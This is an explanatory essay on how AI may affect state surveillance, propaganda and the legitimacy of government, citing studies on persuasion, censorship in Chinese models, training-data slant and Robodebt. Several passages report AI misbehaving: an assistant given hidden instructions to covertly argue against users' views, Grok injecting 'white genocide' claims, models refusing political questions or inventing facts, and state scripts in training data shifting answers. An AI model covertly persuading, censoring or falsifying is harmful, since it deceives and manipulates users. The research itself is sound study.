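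Counties with more informers may have differed in other ways, such as having had more dissidents to begin with. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared counties on either side of the borders between East Germany's districts. The central government in East Berlin made almost all policy, but each district's Stasi office decided how to watch its own territory, so neighbouring counties could be much alike and still have very different numbers of informers. To further reduce the influence of local conditions, the researchers predicted each county's number of informers from the average in the rest of its district.

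Lichter and colleagues then followed people who had lived in these counties before the Berlin Wall fell, including those who later moved away. An increase of one standard deviation in informers, or 0.14 per cent of the population, lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations about 15 to 20 years later. The same increase reduced income by €84 a month and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People from the more heavily watched counties were less interested in politics and less likely to intend to vote. Trust fell before incomes did, which fits the explanation that people who distrust each other do less business together. Lower educational attainment accounts for much of the economic loss. The version published in 2021 also reports lasting damage to trust in other people and in institutions.

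AI surveillance might harm friendships less than human informers do, because a phone can report its owner's messages without turning the owner's friends into informers. People could respond by talking in person. But they would have at least as much reason to distrust the state and the companies that run the software.

The Stasi's surveillance did not save the East German regime. In the local elections of May 1989, officials announced that 98.85 per cent of voters had backed the official list. In October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. The ruling party's successor won 16.4 per cent in the free election of March 1990. The Stasi had kept people obedient for decades, but few were willing to defend the government once others began to oppose it openly.

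### Measuring support where people are afraid

An absence of protest may mean that people are content, that they are afraid, or that they don't know how many others agree with them. A survey won't show which is true if respondents suspect that the police will see their answers. The people who refuse to take part may also be the most hostile to the government, so even honest answers would overstate support for it.

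List experiments give people some protection when researchers ask about their political views. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. They show one group three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and ask only how many are true. The other group gets the same question with a fourth statement added, "I support the government". If the averages are 1.4 and 2.0, the difference of 0.6 means about 60 per cent support the government, although no respondent has revealed their own view.

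Timothy Frye and colleagues used list experiments in Russia in early 2015 for *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017). They estimated support for Putin at about 80 per cent, within ten percentage points of the share who said they supported him when asked directly. His popularity then, a year after the annexation of Crimea, seems to have been largely genuine. In China, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found a much larger gap in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but list experiments put support at only 50 to 70 per cent.

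List experiments are imprecise, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points or more either way when each group has 500 people. They also reveal the answers of anyone for whom all four statements, or none of them, are true. In a country where people assume that software records everything they type, some respondents may not trust the method, so the Chinese figures could still be too high. List experiments also can't show whether sincere support comes from good government or from censorship and propaganda.

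### Citizens' own use of AI

Citizens can use AI to watch the state too. Page describes Rosie, software that Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to look for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to research political questions improved their knowledge about as much as an ordinary internet search did. The Syrian Archive, a group that preserves videos of Syria's civil war, has used image recognition to find cluster munitions in a collection too large for people to watch.

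These examples show that AI can help people investigate governments, but not that it helps them organise against one. The evidence on organising is mostly about older technology. Several studies reviewed in *AI-tocracy* found that social media and mobile internet helped protest movements. In Kuran's model, a technology that let people safely learn how many others shared their views could be very dangerous to an unpopular government, because it would raise S without anyone having to protest first.

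Governments usually have better data than protesters. The police may hold everyone's identity photographs, camera footage and phone records, while protesters have mainly public information and what they film themselves. Governments can also arrest people who build rival tools. During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, a protester, Colin Cheung, experimented with face recognition to identify officers who had hidden their badges. The police arrested him and tried to unlock his phone by holding it up to his face.

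## Persuasion, propaganda and national AI models

Surveillance can stop people from acting on their opinions, but it doesn't make those opinions more favourable to the government. A government that wants people to believe in its right to rule has to persuade them or control what they learn. AI could help by openly arguing the government's case to citizens through chatbots. It could also help more subtly, if the assistants people use for everyday tasks such as finding recipes and filling in tax forms describe the government slightly too favourably. A government can also fill the web with its own articles, which AI models around the world then learn from.

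### Open argument

AI systems are now more persuasive than skilled people in open argument by text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked participants to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a person, and rate it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the policies, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

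| Persuader | Average shift compared with a non-political chat (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human speed and length, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders made more false claims. A government with a weak case could therefore still persuade people, at least where nobody can correct it.

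The AI also persuaded people to give more money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI increased it by 21p.

But most of the change in opinion had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A government could use such conversations to win a referendum held soon afterwards, but it would have to repeat them to keep people's loyalty.

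Other experiments have also found AI persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. However, AI may be better at weakening convictions than at strengthening them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, chatbots made people less confident of their views on subjects such as housing and immigration for up to 21 days, but chatbots told to reinforce people's views did not make them more confident. If the same is true of patriotism, AI would help a government undermine its critics' beliefs more than it would help deepen its supporters' loyalty. Critics could also use AI to weaken that loyalty.

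### Quiet slant in everyday use

Few people choose to spend a quarter of an hour arguing about policy with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary use. They built an assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

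Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with the covert argument, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and by 21 points with the open conversation.

The assistant had few opportunities to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of participants never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Passing remarks also had little effect on the people who saw them. Participants whose usual conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many of these arguments as those with the fewest, but their views did not change any more. Participants who used the covert version were more likely to think it biased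 and less willing to keep using it.

Direct campaigns therefore look more promising for a government than covert remarks repeated over weeks. If one voter in 20 had an open conversation with an effect of 21 points, opinion in the whole electorate would move by about 1 point, as much as in eight weeks of covert argument aimed at everyone. A government might find it hard to get even one voter in 20 to take part, but it would only need to do so shortly before a vote.

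Slow indoctrination is harder to rule out. Weekly surveys showed no sign of the covert effect building up, but eight weeks is much shorter than a childhood. A government could also do things that Velez and colleagues did not try, such as banning rival assistants so that annoyed users could not switch, or making pupils discuss the nation's history with an AI tutor every week, which would be much closer to an open conversation than to a passing remark. It could also have an assistant leave things out. An assistant has to wait for a suitable moment to bring up basic income, but it can omit a massacre from every answer about a country's history. Velez and colleagues tested added arguments, so their results provide little evidence about omissions.

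### What models learn from

Governments can influence AI models they don't control. In China, the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public AI training set of web text for close copies of these scripts and of articles from a party study app. They found matches for 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would miss most of the copies.

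To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on scripted articles. After training on 6,400 articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on 64,000 articles changed the model's description of China from an autocracy to a democratic country.

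Commercial models show the pattern we would expect if they had learned from similar text. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which language each answer was originally in. They found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time, but saw no such difference on questions that weren't about China. When an AI model was the judge, it found the Chinese answer more favourable 84 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus.

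Waight and colleagues also studied 37 countries, each home to most of the speakers of its main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more models' answers in its language favoured its government, compared with their answers in English. This is only a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, but the experiment with Llama 2 makes the explanation plausible. The main findings held when the researchers repeated some of the tests on newer models.

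The supply of independent news for training AI models is shrinking. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined pages from state and public broadcasters in English web data. The share of those pages from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The latest jump occurred mainly because independent broadcasters stopped letting AI developers' software copy their sites, while government outlets mostly still allowed it. This may not matter much in English, where all these outlets together supplied only about 0.2 per cent of pages, but it could matter a great deal in smaller languages. They supplied 7.8 per cent of pages in Belarusian and 17.8 per cent in Uyghur.

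Assistants also look things up while answering. Li and colleagues gave four models articles from a country's state media and asked who owned disputed territories. The answers shifted towards that country's claims, especially when the articles were in English and meant for foreigners. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at judging sources. Still, a government could influence answers this way within days, without waiting for a new model.

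### Models from different countries

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then rated how favourable its own description was. A scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in the answers.

Answers varied with both the language used and the model's maker. Answers in English, French and Spanish were more pluralist than those in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Answers in Russian were relatively favourable to politicians who supported nationalisation and central government. Compared with American models answering in English, Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders and less favourable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese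 human rights activists.

These results suggest that a model can favour statism or nationalism without anyone planning it, but they don't show that this changes readers' minds. A slightly warmer biography of a dead minister is an even weaker form of persuasion than the remarks about basic income, though readers may be less likely to notice it.

### China's rules for AI answers

The Chinese government's 2023 rules for generative AI require models to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or calls for the overthrow of the socialist system. A more detailed standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, describes how companies get approval. They submit 2,000 test questions,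 and the model must either refuse or stay within the approved line on at least 90 per cent of them. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of the harmless questions. Companies must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords.

The rules also cover matters such as discrimination and copyright, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that a draft of the standard was mainly meant to prevent content the Communist Party finds objectionable. It also doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

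In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, and the others less than 3 per cent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so poor technology can't explain the whole gap. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate came out before the 2023 rules took effect, which fits the view that the rules increased refusals, but it is only one model.

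The official line also appears in answers about other countries. CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. Asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, soon moved on to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. The table gives the share of answers on the ten most sensitive topics in which material about China displaced discussion of the country in question.

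| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

CEIAS put each question to each model only once, and an AI model scored the answers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Pan and Xu found that a model's origin affected refusals much more than the language of the question did. But language made a large difference to official rhetoric in three of CEIAS's four models.

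Answers like the one about Australia are poor propaganda, because the person asking can see that something is wrong. Refusals don't create loyalty either, but they keep people from learning about past protests and opposition leaders, which makes it harder for critics to find each other. Chinese censorship is decades older than AI, yet the list experiments suggest that many people in China don't support the party, even if they say they do when asked directly.

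### National models elsewhere

Many governments want "sovereign" AI models that their own country controls, partly for strategic reasons and partly because American and Chinese models work less well in smaller languages. Such a model may spread a government's ideology, or it may just work well in the local language. If its answers seem slanted, researchers can look for the cause by putting the same questions to foreign models in that language. A slant that all the models share probably comes from the available text, while one that appears only in the national model more likely comes from its makers.

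Arabic models show some evidence of ideology. Jais comes from G42, a company chaired by the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser, and Silma comes from a Saudi company. Buyl and colleagues found that these two models' answers leaned furthest towards conservative nationalism, even compared with other models' answers in Arabic. Their makers may have intended this, or may simply have trained them on more Arabic text than competitors used.

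European projects make political choices too. Teuken, a German-led model, was meant to reflect European values, and its answers in French and Spanish leaned strongly pluralist. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European-language model whose developers filter Russian state propaganda out of its training data, citing a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian material across Europe. They also apply special filters to Russian-language text on topics such as gay rights, because Russian law punishes one side of the debate. This is reasonable, but a government could use the same method to remove criticism of itself.

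In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released the model Apertus in 2025 and documented its training data so that outsiders can check it. Singapore's national programme has built models for Southeast Asian languages from foreign models, including Alibaba's Qwen. In CEIAS's test, Qwen gave no useful answer to 97.5 per cent of questions about Taiwan, often responding instead that Taiwan was part of China. A government that adds its own languages to such a model may first have to remove another government's ideology.

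So far, national models in democracies seem to support local languages more than they promote nationalism. This could change under a new government, especially if ministers control the model and citizens can't easily use another.

### Print and radio

In *Imagined Communities* (1983), the political scientist Benedict Anderson argued that printers seeking profit unintentionally helped create nations. Early printers sold mostly Latin books to a small educated public. Once they had supplied that market, they began printing more in everyday languages. These had many dialects, so to sell widely the printers needed a standard German or French. People who would never meet could now read the same books, and later the same newspaper on the same morning, and they began to think of themselves as one community.

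AI differs from print in ways that could weaken this effect. Newspaper readers knew that thousands of others were reading the same words, but a chatbot writes a separate answer for each person. Printers also needed enough customers to publish profitably in a language, which favoured large languages, whereas one AI model can work in dozens. This could help Catalan or Breton speakers keep their languages, and so strengthen their national feeling against the central state. A common language is also not enough to create a single nation, since Spanish America split into many countries that shared a printed language.

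Radio is a better guide to propaganda. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena and colleagues compared parts of Germany with stronger and weaker radio signals. While the Weimar Republic's governments controlled political broadcasts, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could listen. In 1932 the republic brought radio fully under state control, which made it easier for the Nazis to use the stations once Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. By the election five weeks later, the stations were broadcasting for the Nazis and winning them votes.

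In May 2025 a change at the American company xAI caused its chatbot Grok to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball. If a careful democratic government built a public model, the next government could take control of it and change it just as easily.

Adena and colleagues also found that radio propaganda against Jews worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where there was little. Nationalist AI would probably also have the most effect on people who already lean that way. The analogy is weaker where people can choose between assistants, since German listeners had few stations. People can also question an AI assistant, which they couldn't do with a radio broadcast.

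### Foreign models and competing persuaders

AI can also make it easier to get around national propaganda. Someone who reads only Turkmen can find very little independent news, but an assistant could translate or explain a foreign newspaper for them. China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, but a government can't easily block a model that people have copied onto their own computers. But open models can also carry propaganda across borders, and anyone can download the four Chinese models that CEIAS tested.

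People also have to want foreign news. In a study published in 2019, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools to bypass China's internet censorship. About half the students never used them, and those who did rarely looked at foreign news. After the researchers temporarily paid students to answer quizzes about such news, many kept reading it and became more critical of the government. AI might help by making such news easier to find. But Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in 2009 that East Germans who could receive West German television were more satisfied with the communist regime, apparently because the broadcasts kept them entertained.

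Where parties compete freely, their chatbots may largely cancel each other out, much as their advertisements do. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then shift to the AI companies, which decide what their models will argue for. In a one-party state, the opposition cannot legally run a chatbot to counter the government's. AI persuasion is therefore most likely to strengthen governments that already face no competition.

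Citizens can use AI to check what officials tell them. Page suggests that they could quickly compare a politician's claims with the evidence and with the politician's earlier statements, which might discourage dubious claims. Page adds that this works only if assistants serve their users and companies have little central influence over the content. People who doubt a minister's figures could also ask assistants from two countries the same question, if their government allows both.

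## Authority from good results and from the machine's expertise

A government can win acceptance without propaganda if AI helps it deliver growth, better health care and safer streets. Officials may also find it easier to impose an unpopular decision if they can present it as the work of a competent, impartial machine.

### Support based on results

China provides the most evidence on output legitimacy in a state without free national elections. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) reports on eight rounds of face-to-face interviews with more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016. The table gives the share of people who were fairly or very satisfied with each level of government.

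| Level of government | 2003 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 86.1% | 93.1% |
| Provincial | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| County | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| Township | 43.6% | 70.2% |

Satisfaction rose most with county and township governments, which provide most basic services. It also rose more among poorer people and in inland regions, where the state was building a safety net. In villages, basic medical insurance coverage rose from 32 per cent in 2005 to 82.8 per cent in 2011. People were more satisfied in places with better roads, less inequality between town and country, and higher local spending on education, health and welfare. These three factors largely explain why satisfaction rose more among poorer and inland people.

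Officials also became better at dealing with individual requests. Among the roughly 15 per cent of respondents who had dealt with local officials in the previous year, the share who said officials had completely resolved their problem rose from 19.3 per cent in 2004 to 55.9 per cent in 2016. AI could speed up this kind of casework elsewhere.

The list experiments in China suggest that fear inflates such figures. It probably does so more for national leaders than for township governments, since more than half of respondents were willing to criticise the latter in 2003. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025) concludes that the Communist Party still has broad support, and that growth in people's own incomes is a particularly important reason.

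Even in China, support does not depend only on results. Truex reports that village elections increased trust in the lowest level of government, but mainly where villagers had a meaningful choice. Improving government can also expose its faults. President Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption showed people that the party wanted clean officials, but also how much corruption there was. AI that uncovered more fraud might have both effects.

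Support based on results can fall when the results get worse. Satisfaction with China's township governments dropped from 63.8 per cent in 2011 to 54.8 per cent in 2015, as the economy slowed. Satisfaction recovered in 2016 although growth did not, so growth can't be the whole explanation. Cunningham and colleagues warn that people used to rising living standards will expect them to keep rising, and that those who praise officials for successes may also blame them for failures. By 2025 Truex saw growing economic dissatisfaction and concern about fairness.

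Support for a government can fall even during a boom, as it did in Singapore. The People's Action Party has governed since 1959 and has made the country one of the richest in the world. It holds regular elections, although strict limits on protest and a compliant press have hampered the opposition. In 2010 the economy grew by more than 14 per cent. Yet in the election of May 2011 the party won only 60 per cent of the vote, its lowest share since independence, because voters were angry about expensive flats, crowded trains and high immigration. The government then built more flats, slowed immigration and cut ministers' pay, and the party's share rose to 70 per cent in 2015. The government had learned what was wrong partly from an election, a warning that a ruler who relied only on good results for authority would not get.

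### Whether abundance would be enough

Even if advanced AI makes an economy grow much faster, the government may still have to explain disappointing years, because people may judge growth by what they are used to. Suppose they compare each year's growth with the average of the previous five years. If AI raises growth from 3 to 10 per cent, the first year beats expectations by 7 percentage points. After five such years, people expect 10 per cent, and it wins the government no extra credit. If growth then falls to 6 per cent, it is 4 points below expectations, and people are disappointed even though their incomes are growing twice as fast as they did before AI.

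This is only an illustration, and some improvements probably don't wear off this way. Someone whose child survives leukaemia because of a new drug is unlikely to take it for granted five years later. The Chinese surveys suggest that people value security, such as health insurance, as well as growth, and a rich enough government could keep providing that security through a recession.

But more output doesn't always make people more content. The economist Richard Easterlin and colleagues found in 2012 that life satisfaction in China did not rise between 1990 and 2010, although consumption per person grew about fourfold. Satisfaction fell during the 1990s, when state firms laid off workers who had expected jobs and benefits for life, and later partly recovered. AI could likewise make a country richer while putting its people out of work, and state payments might not make up for the loss.

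Some goods, such as flats in the centre of Singapore and high social status, would also stay scarce. Abundance would therefore make output legitimacy more secure against poverty and ordinary recessions, but not against complaints about who gets what. These complaints might even grow if people came to believe the government could fix anything it wanted to.

### Presenting a decision as the machine's

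Officials used calculations to give their decisions authority long before AI. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to strict numerical rules when outsiders distrust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed formal cost-benefit rules for its dams while power companies, railways and rival agencies were challenging its choices. A minister who defends a budget by saying that an AI system recommended it would similarly be appealing to a calculation rather than to their own judgement.

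Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, tested how AI involvement in a political decision affects its perceived legitimacy. In April 2019 they gave 572 members of a German online panel a short text about the EU's annual budget. Some participants read that politicians decided the budget, some that an AI system decided it alone, and the rest that AI proposed it and politicians passed it. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending. Participants then rated how much say citizens had (input legitimacy), how fair and appropriate the process was, and whether the budget would achieve its goals and was acceptable to them (output legitimacy).

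*With AI through the energy crisis* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) used similar questions in a summer 2022 survey of 1,205 Germans about where to put wind turbines. An AI system proposed the sites in one version and a citizens' council did in the other, with a regional authority making the final decision in both.

The table shows how each arrangement with AI compared with the one without it, on a five-point scale.

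| Arrangement | Input legitimacy | Fairness of the process | Output legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU budget: AI decides alone | 0.49 lower | 0.35 lower | Goals 0.22 lower, acceptance 0.35 lower |
| EU budget: AI proposes, politicians decide | 0.26 lower | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Wind turbines: AI proposes, authority decides | 0.23 lower | No clear difference | No clear difference |

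People were less willing to accept the same budget when they thought a machine had chosen it, which suggests that a minister could lose support by crediting a decision to AI. Participants also rated the existing process poorly, at 1.9 out of 5 for input legitimacy, but still preferred it. When AI only made proposals, the decision lost some input legitimacy and gained no output legitimacy. Part of the gap in the wind turbine study may come from the citizens' council, which gives people more say than ordinary planning does. Telling participants that energy was a matter of national security made no clear difference, though many Germans already thought so in the summer of 2022.

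Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, found that AI can both raise trust in government and reduce people's sense of control over it. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in Britain who read descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. When the text described AI doing routine work and bringing clear benefits, trust rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. The trust questions asked whether the government acts in citizens' interests and makes quick, good decisions, so they come close to measuring output legitimacy. The feeling of having lost control over government, which is closer to input legitimacy, also rose, by 0.36 points.

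Other participants read about the same benefits along with a warning that officials could no longer manage without AI, that people could not fully challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them. Trust then fell below its level for human officials. Among those warned about dependence on AI, 81.6 per cent felt a lack of control, compared with 45.4 per cent for human officials. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success", because early gains in efficiency lead governments to use more AI until its drawbacks become obvious.

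The experiment probably exaggerates both effects. The text about human officials described only how they do the job now, so some of the gain in trust may be a response to good news of any kind. No participant read a warning that human officials can also be secretive and hard to challenge.

### Who accepts AI in government

Surveys show the same preference for AI as an assistant. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm*, asked 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan to rate two uses of AI from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support). Using AI to help members of parliament make better decisions scored 2.12 in the UK and 2.48 in Japan, while using it to make decisions instead of politicians scored 1.40 and 2.21. Nearly four in five British respondents rejected the second use outright.

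The preference for human decision-makers extends beyond parliaments. In a six-country study listed by Harvard Kennedy School (2025), strong majorities preferred a human to an algorithm across ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks. Telling participants about the human's expertise increased the majority by only 3 percentage points, so they seem to have wanted a person for reasons other than competence.

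Some newer evidence is more favourable to AI. CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026) describes a survey in which almost 40 per cent of respondents trusted an AI system more than a person to weigh their interests fairly in decisions affecting daily life, while about 31 per cent trusted a person more. The question compared AI with an unnamed person, not with an elected parliament, but the result suggests that many people see AI as fair. A government might therefore find it easier to let AI decide individual cases than to let it make policy.

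Getting used to AI may not be enough to change people's attitudes toward it. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to either a human manager or an "AI boss" and surveyed them weeks later. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), the experience had little effect on their views about AI in government, but factual information changed those views significantly.

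Officials could also try to make people think less of human judgement. University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment in which more than 11,000 people in eight European countries answered questions about discrimination by recruiters. People who first thought about AI became more critical of human recruiters, while those who first thought about discrimination by humans worried less about discrimination by AI. A government that kept reminding people of corrupt or biased officials might make automated decisions more acceptable.

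But a government has to be trusted before AI can add much to its authority, so the governments that most need that authority are the least likely to gain it. Pickering and colleagues found that people who trusted the government were more willing to let AI assist members of parliament. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study in Thailand in which trust in the government's AI depended largely on trust in the government itself.

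### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and expanded in 2016, shows how an automated decision can carry authority it doesn't deserve. The welfare agency, Centrelink, paid benefits every two weeks based on what people had earned in that fortnight, while the tax office had annual income figures. Robodebt's software divided a person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

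This method gives the wrong answer for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student worked for half the year, earning $2,000 a fortnight, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits. The student's income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The software would count $1,000 of unreported income for every fortnight on benefits.

Before the scheme, officials usually checked a discrepancy with the employer before they raised a debt. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove it, often by finding payslips from years earlier. If they couldn't, the software calculated the debt from their average income. The number of letters went from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government sent some debts to private collectors and took others out of people's tax refunds. A royal commission later heard from the mothers of two young men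 who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts under the scheme.

People could appeal, but their victories didn't stop the scheme. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful unless the law was changed. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against debts based on it. The government did not challenge those rulings in court, so they set no precedent, and the letters continued. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government finally conceded that such a debt was unlawful. In 2020 it agreed to refund $721 million. The royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further $475 million in compensation.

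The effect on trust is hard to measure. In both 2016 and 2019, about a quarter of respondents to the Australian Election Study, a national survey, said they trusted people in government. But most Australians never received a letter, so a national average could hide a large loss of trust among those who did. Some of them told the commission they no longer trusted the government. In the Netherlands, false accusations of childcare benefit fraud brought down the government in January 2021, yet the prime minister's party won the most seats in the election two months later.

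Robodebt used simple arithmetic. Advanced AI could read payslips and notice when someone had changed jobs, so it would be much less likely to make the same mistake. But it couldn't have made officials listen to their own lawyers, and it might have made the debts look more convincing.

### Rule by systems that nobody can question

Even an accurate system can be objectionable. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean government by computer systems that citizens can't understand or take part in. He warns that if algorithms make better decisions than people do, each new use of them will seem reasonable, and human participation will gradually disappear. Danaher considers resisting such systems, which would mean giving up their benefits, and accommodating them through human review or more transparency. He doubts that either would be enough, because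 reviewers may be unable to follow what the system does.

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that those who hold power must be able to explain its use to the whole political community, not only to the people it affects. Citizens must be able to tell whether officials are following proper procedures and whether they have the right to decide at all. On this view, Robodebt would have been wrong even if everyone who received a letter had got a clear explanation of the sum. The public also needed to know that the debts had no basis in law.

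Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, consider a more ambitious proposal, to replace voting with AI that works out what everyone wants. They answer that there is no single collective will for it to find. In one of their examples, seven voters rank three candidates:

- Four voters prefer A to B and B to C.
- Two voters prefer B to C and C to A.
- One voter prefers C to B and B to A.

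If each voter has one vote, A wins with four votes. If a first place is worth two points and a second place one, B wins with nine points to A's eight. Both rules are reasonable, and an AI system would have to use one of them or another rule. In an election, voters know the rule beforehand and can see that everyone's vote counts the same. They could not check this if a language model combined millions of written opinions.

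Revel and Pénigaud add that citizens can hold elected officials and judges responsible for their decisions, but not an AI system. They also worry about blind deference. An elected government's authority depends on voters being able to take it away, but few people would feel qualified to overrule a system they believed to be superintelligent. The argument about responsibility is weaker where a minister must still answer for what the AI does, as ministers eventually did in the Robodebt inquiry.

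### The case for judging by results

The best reply to these objections is that good outcomes help make a government legitimate. Raz's view of authority implies this, and Revel and Pénigaud accept that outcomes count to some extent. Starke and Lünich cite research suggesting that an algorithm could raise refugees' employment by 40 to 70 per cent by choosing better places for them to live. A refugee who would otherwise be out of work might reasonably care more about getting a job than about understanding the algorithm.

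People also accept many things that nobody can fully explain. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it worked. Governments could test AI systems by comparing the systems' decisions with those of officials in randomised trials and publishing the results. This would partly satisfy Lazar, since citizens could check how well a system performed without understanding how it worked.

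A test of an AI system can measure only the outcomes someone has chosen to count. An algorithm that finds refugees jobs may send them far from their relatives, and no test can settle how much that matters. The argument that good results give a system authority is therefore strongest where people agree about the goal, as with detecting cancer or forecasting floods, and weakest for budgets and criminal sentences. It also gives no reason to abolish appeals, since appeals often reveal mistakes that nobody thought to test for.

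### AI that helps citizens deliberate

AI can also strengthen the input side of legitimacy. Revel and Pénigaud propose a tool that would collect people's views in their own words, show them facts and opposing arguments, and summarise where the group agreed and disagreed. Citizens and politicians could use the summary as advice but would not be bound by it. Compared with a citizens' assembly, the tool could include far more people and would not have to start from questions chosen by the organisers. But its users would never meet and would be less likely to feel responsible for a shared proposal.

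In experiments published in 2024, Google DeepMind tested a related system, the Habermas Machine, with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Small groups wrote down their opinions on political questions, and the AI drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But the groups had only about five members each, and Revel and Pénigaud doubt that the method would work for thousands of people, because it trains a separate model of each participant's preferences.

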